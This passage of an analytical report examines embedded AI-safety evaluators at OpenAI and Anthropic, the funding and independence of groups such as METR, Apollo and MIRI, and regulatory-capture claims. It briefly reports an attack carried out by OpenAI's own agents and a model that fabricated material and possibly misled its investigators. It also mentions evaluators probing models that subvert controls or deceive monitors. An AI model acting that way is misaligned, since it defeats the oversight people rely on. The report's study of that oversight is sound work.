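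The amount of material also limited the investigation. Most of the transcripts were far too long for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model missed data, made things up and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. The analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, but METR took no payment.

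OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. But METR also disclosed, to its credit, that it had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. This suggests that investigators who need an invitation will write slightly gentler reports than those who don't.

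### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator should be able to stay longer than a few days and see more than the files the company has chosen. METR and Redwood began trying this at OpenAI on 21 July, with one researcher each. For three weeks the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but only with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, reports that they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including its monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The public got only a broad summary of the evaluators' 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

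On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Negotiating the details was harder. Both companies wanted a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more flexible and announced its agreement with METR in October. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside them).

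| Arrangement | Subject | Staff or extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people | Anthropic has no veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
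| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed | One very large training run in the first phase | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | A team of interpretability researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

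METR's access to Anthropic is the broadest. METR staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and they can use roughly the same internal systems as the teams that assess risk for the company. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the details of model architecture. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's other evaluators get much less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

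METR needed this kind of access to measure how much Anthropic's AI research had sped up. Anthropic had no veto over that report, but it still exercised some control by redacting parts of it.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower because each covers an agreed set of questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training rewards models for subverting their controls and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about doing so. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether the company's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR can set its own priorities, but only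 within the training run it is assessing.

The rules about talking to staff may matter most. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with something awkward to report would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

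Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and said that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. He seems right, because someone who could speak only to approved colleagues about agreed subjects would not have what most people call employee-like access.

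Payment arrangements are clearer at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators should not own its shares or receive its funding. METR does not take payment from any company for its assessments. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

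None of these evaluators appears to have the power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank doesn't choose them. METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone with more power acts on them.

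### People who move between the two

Some of the influence comes from people who used to work at the companies. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded the team that became METR. Daniel Kokotajlo also worked there, as did Heidy Khlaaf, who left in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute. People like them know what to ask a company and which answers to distrust. Khlaaf, who has also worked on safety in other industries, rejects the argument that trade secrets prevent proper inspection, because inspectors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also want to protect their secrets.

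Others move from outside organisations to the companies, as Joe Carlsmith did when he joined Anthropic. They can argue for safety in meetings that outsiders never hear about, so their influence is hard to measure. Their employer can also dismiss them. Because people move in both directions, evaluators sometimes assess the work of friends and former colleagues.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase that it intends to expand.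 The agreements' narrow terms support Korbak's description, but they do not establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for supporting outside access.

### What the companies now accept

When FLI asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer agreed. Amodei made his September 2026 promise about evaluators in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which also proposed international cooperation and coordination between companies on the speed of progress. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" then won wide support from people in the industry.

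These statements commit the companies to less than they seem to. The only step Anthropic promised to take on its own concerns embedded evaluators, which do not require it to slow down. Pacing depends on agreement with its rivals, and neither company has said what speed would be too fast. Safety organisations could reasonably count it as progress that the heads of these companies now say the frontier is moving too quickly, but the statements do not amount to a pause.

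Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on superintelligence, in which they agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Its terms are much less demanding than the compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act, but it includes Meta and xAI, which have been among the companies least willing to accept outside scrutiny.

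In late November OpenAI proposed limiting how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. That is closer in spirit to what MIRI wants than anything a leading developer had suggested before. But such a limit would first require agreement on how to measure relative intelligence. A model can be far better than any person at some kinds of mathematics and still be worse than a competent office worker at judging which task matters. A limit on average ability would allow a model to be far better than people at hacking, and a limit on every ability would already rule out present models.

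### Why the companies moved

The timing suggests that the incidents of summer 2026 did a lot to change the companies' behaviour. METR had argued against relying on release tests 18 months before the Hugging Face attack, but the companies did not promise employee-like access until two months after the attack. OpenAI was also under legal pressure when it announced its four agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, and that the state's attorney general had counted 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". OpenAI itself linked the agreements to the White House accord.

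The incidents cannot explain everything, though. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's unpublished risk assessments in October 2025, and in March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI began so soon after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents that the parties had probably planned it earlier. Without this work, the companies would have had no experienced evaluators to invite in September, and might not have known what to ask them to do.

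Commercial motives also fit the evidence. Companies present outside evaluation as a way to keep advancing safely without slowing down, which makes it attractive to a business under pressure to act. Competition can help, as when Altman matched Amodei's promise the same day. But a company gets much of the public credit for a promise before it bears most of the burden of keeping it, which may be why OpenAI's terms in November were so much narrower than what it said in September.

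The safety organisations have had most success with measures that demand little of a company, such as publishing a framework or answering a questionnaire. They got deeper access after an incident made it harder for a company to refuse. They have not yet obtained a lasting promise to stop development, since Anthropic withdrew its pledge when keeping it might have meant losing ground to competitors.

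## Funding, independence and critics

Most safety-only organisations have little to sell, so they depend mainly on donations. A few very rich people give much of the money, and some of these donors have also invested in the companies that the organisations study and criticise.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came next in 2025 with about $60 million. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 89 grants.

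Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the 2025 money in the digest. Its share would fall to a little over half in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025. An organisation that took this money while studying OpenAI's models would have a clear conflict of interest. All these figures are rough. Many are the compiler's guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another.

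MIRI's finances show how much one donor can matter. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million from about 350 donors and Tallinn's fund, which matched some of their gifts. Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

METR has grown even faster. It received about $17 million in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles this to get $142 million a year, but the $71 million is in commitments,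 which donors may pay over several years.

METR lists more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. The list does not include amounts, but METR looks less dependent than MIRI on any one donor.

FLI's largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* values it at $665.8 million when he gave it. He gave it in cryptocurrency, so FLI may have ended up with a rather different amount to spend. FLI owes most of its wealth to one person, but because he can't take the gift back, it is freer than an organisation that has to ask the same donor for money every year.

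| Organisation | Recent or main funding | Dependence on one source |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $16.3 million from the 2025 fundraiser and early 2026 gifts | Moskovitz gave 61% |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Many donors |
| FLI | $665.8 million gift in 2021 | Buterin, through a single past gift |
| Epoch AI | $26.1 million from Coefficient in 2026 | Heavy reliance on Coefficient |
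| Apollo Research | Fees from AI companies, and investors | Depends on customers more than donors |

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks, is a useful outside comparison for the nine organisations compared at the start of this report because it publishes the large gifts it receives, with dates. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026.

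### Independence as an auditor would judge it

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) applies financial auditors' long experience of conflicts of interest to AI evaluators. An evaluator might go easy on a company because it depends on that company's contracts, owns its shares, or hopes to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

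Unlike Apollo, METR takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, though its earlier rule was looser. In a fundraising post under the name elizabethbarnes, METR's founder wrote that it would accept gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and employees supplied less than half of its funding.

Apollo Research asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and bars Apollo from taking other grants or investments from those companies. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it. These rules are sensible, and the fees make Apollo less dependent on philanthropists. But a company that disliked Apollo's last report could decline to buy another. METR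 avoids this problem by not charging for its work.

METR accepts free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge customers to process. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives, because companies provide it for general research as well as evaluations. The access can be worth a lot of money, as OpenAI's credits for the Hugging Face investigation were.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to stand aside from an audit of someone they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same under that standard.

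Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges therefore rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors.

Most of these facts are hard to dispute, because METR published several of them itself. The point about staff is fair if METR is supposed to watch everything Anthropic does, but less fair if METR is answering a narrow question, such as how fast Anthropic's research is going. Gyges also goes too far in calling the bank comparison a "malicious lie" and METR complicit for not correcting it. METR had already said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude.

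The essay appeared a month before METR and Anthropic announced their agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be operationally as well as financially independent of the company. METR is probably financially independent, apart from the tokens. Its operational independence is harder to accept when its team works in Anthropic's offices and on Anthropic's systems.

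### Jobs, friends and the next invitation

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to set common rules for evaluators with a 19-page standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares the standard unfavourably with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or are about to join.

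One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research speed was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the discussions itself, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures. Another METR researcher, Tom Cunningham, worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI after leaving the company, but the report's checklist did not mention his old job. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

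Bak-Coleman also worries about evaluators' ties to competitors of the companies they assess. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's training. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. American heart associations let a panellist with such a tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Evaluators could similarly exclude anyone in job talks with an AI company from the final judgement. Banning all former employees of these companies would be harder, because METR recruits from the same small pool of experts and already struggles to match the companies' pay.

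METR's assessment still found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published the finding in November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

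Close ties do not always produce a favourable report, although nobody can say what a team without those ties would have written. The evidence is better for another pressure on evaluators, the wish to be invited back. METR admitted that this sort of concern affected some of its drafting after the Hugging Face attack. Disclosure forms cannot remove that pressure while companies choose which evaluators get access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a lopsided relationship, in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

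### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. All four now fund AI safety work, Schmidt through Schmidt Sciences and the Center under its new name, Macroscopic.

METR's ban on company money does not cover shareholders. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's SFF, so it has taken money connected with at least two of Anthropic's early investors. It has fewer direct ties to Moskovitz. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

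In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass used connections like these to make an accusation that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gained from alarming stories about AI and from METR's reviews, and that it helped pay for both. Protos reported the claim without checking whether it was true. Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares were all in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself.

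Putting the shares in a foundation removes the personal profit but leaves an interest in Anthropic's success, because the foundation can give away more if the company does well. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion, or more than seven years of Coefficient's AI safety grants at the rate expected for 2026.

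But these donors have not behaved like people protecting an investment. Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants an international halt that would destroy much of Anthropic's business. Tallinn's stated priorities for his fund include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. The more plausible danger is that the head of a small charity might soften a criticism of Anthropic after guessing that it would annoy a funder, without the funder ever asking. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Publishing donors' holdings next to each assessment would at least let readers see where this could have happened, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 does not require it.

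### A close community

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety field keeps itself going. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy where several of them worked, hosted a talk on the project. They examined four kinds of activity:

- online forums and careers advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions

They concluded that the four reinforce each other, and called the result an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their example, an imaginary student joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and chooses a career in AI safety. The student takes a job building language models and keeps reading research on the community's forums. Others like this student work in universities and policy organisations, so the public hears the same ideas from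 several sources.

Grants from the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, sped this up in 2022. They went to many of the organisations and people involved. The fund dissolved within a year, after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and her colleagues observed that the community remained strong.

The paper explains how beliefs spread, not whether they are true. Doctors also train together and read the same journals, and that alone doesn't make their beliefs false. The paper does not examine other AI communities in depth, so it can't show that this one is unusually closed. It does give legislators a reason to be careful about relying on how many organisations agree. If five organisations share a donor and learned their arguments from the same few authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate judgements.

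Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* looks at the field's separation from universities. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, so even this criticism comes from within the field's funding network. According to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, most academics saw the subject as very fringe for years. Safety researchers built their own training programmes and published on their own forums. When Krueger asked why they avoided academic venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers and were too busy.

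The organisations' best reply to criticism that they rely on forum posts is that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also working badly, and some overworked reviewers leave it to ChatGPT. Forum discussions are free to read and can be very detailed. But a forum that admits members partly based on their earlier posts there is a poor place to find errors in its members' shared assumptions.

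Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't read the older work. In a 2025 paper, Christopher Summerfield of the UK AI Security Institute and his colleagues compared research on scheming with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. They warned that people concerned about rogue AI may over-interpret signs of it in the same way, especially when a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the studies. They did not dismiss the risk, but called for more rigorous tests of it.

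The field is also mostly separate from research on present harms. In a 2025 study of 6,442 conference papers, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Critics in AI ethics also object to safety's priorities, arguing that money spent on hypothetical disasters can't help someone whom a biased system has already refused a loan. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi do not address this objection, because they measured people's worries rather than how funders spend their money.

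People in the safety field usually answer that discrimination and surveillance already had researchers and regulators, while hardly anyone was studying loss of control. That was a good answer when a few small institutes did all the work, but it is less convincing now that one funder may spend $1 billion on AI safety in a year. Supporters can still argue that the possible harm is large enough to justify the spending.

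### Do the rules serve the largest companies?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture, which means an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, frightening stories lead to expensive rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Comparing what each side supported is a reasonable way to test the accusation.

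| Proposal | Safety and campaign groups | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | CAIS's advocacy arm and Encode Justice co-sponsored it | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic lobbied to weaken it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Encode co-sponsored it | Anthropic endorsed it |
| Prohibition of superintelligence, 2025–26 | FLI, MIRI and ControlAI want one | No leading developer is known to support the bills |
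| White House accord, 2026 | FLI was asking for compulsory licences that month | Six companies signed it |

Companies mostly fought the strict proposals and accepted the mild ones. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which would be odd if such laws protected OpenAI from competitors. The revenue thresholds in the Californian and New York laws also exempt start-ups from the main duties.

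The accusation is stronger against Anthropic alone. It already had a safety framework when SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory, so the law required less change from it than from rivals that had done little. It also helped fund Public First's election campaigns. Anthropic does stand to gain from such rules, but a rule can benefit a company and also make people safer.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged Clark and Amodei to be sincere. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but thought this made matters worse, because a company that warns of the danger and builds the technology anyway makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to build it.

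Shapira's complaint is nearly the opposite of Sacks's, and the record supports Shapira's more strongly. The leading companies gained more from weak rules, such as the voluntary accord, than from strict ones, and the safety organisations had mostly asked for strict rules.
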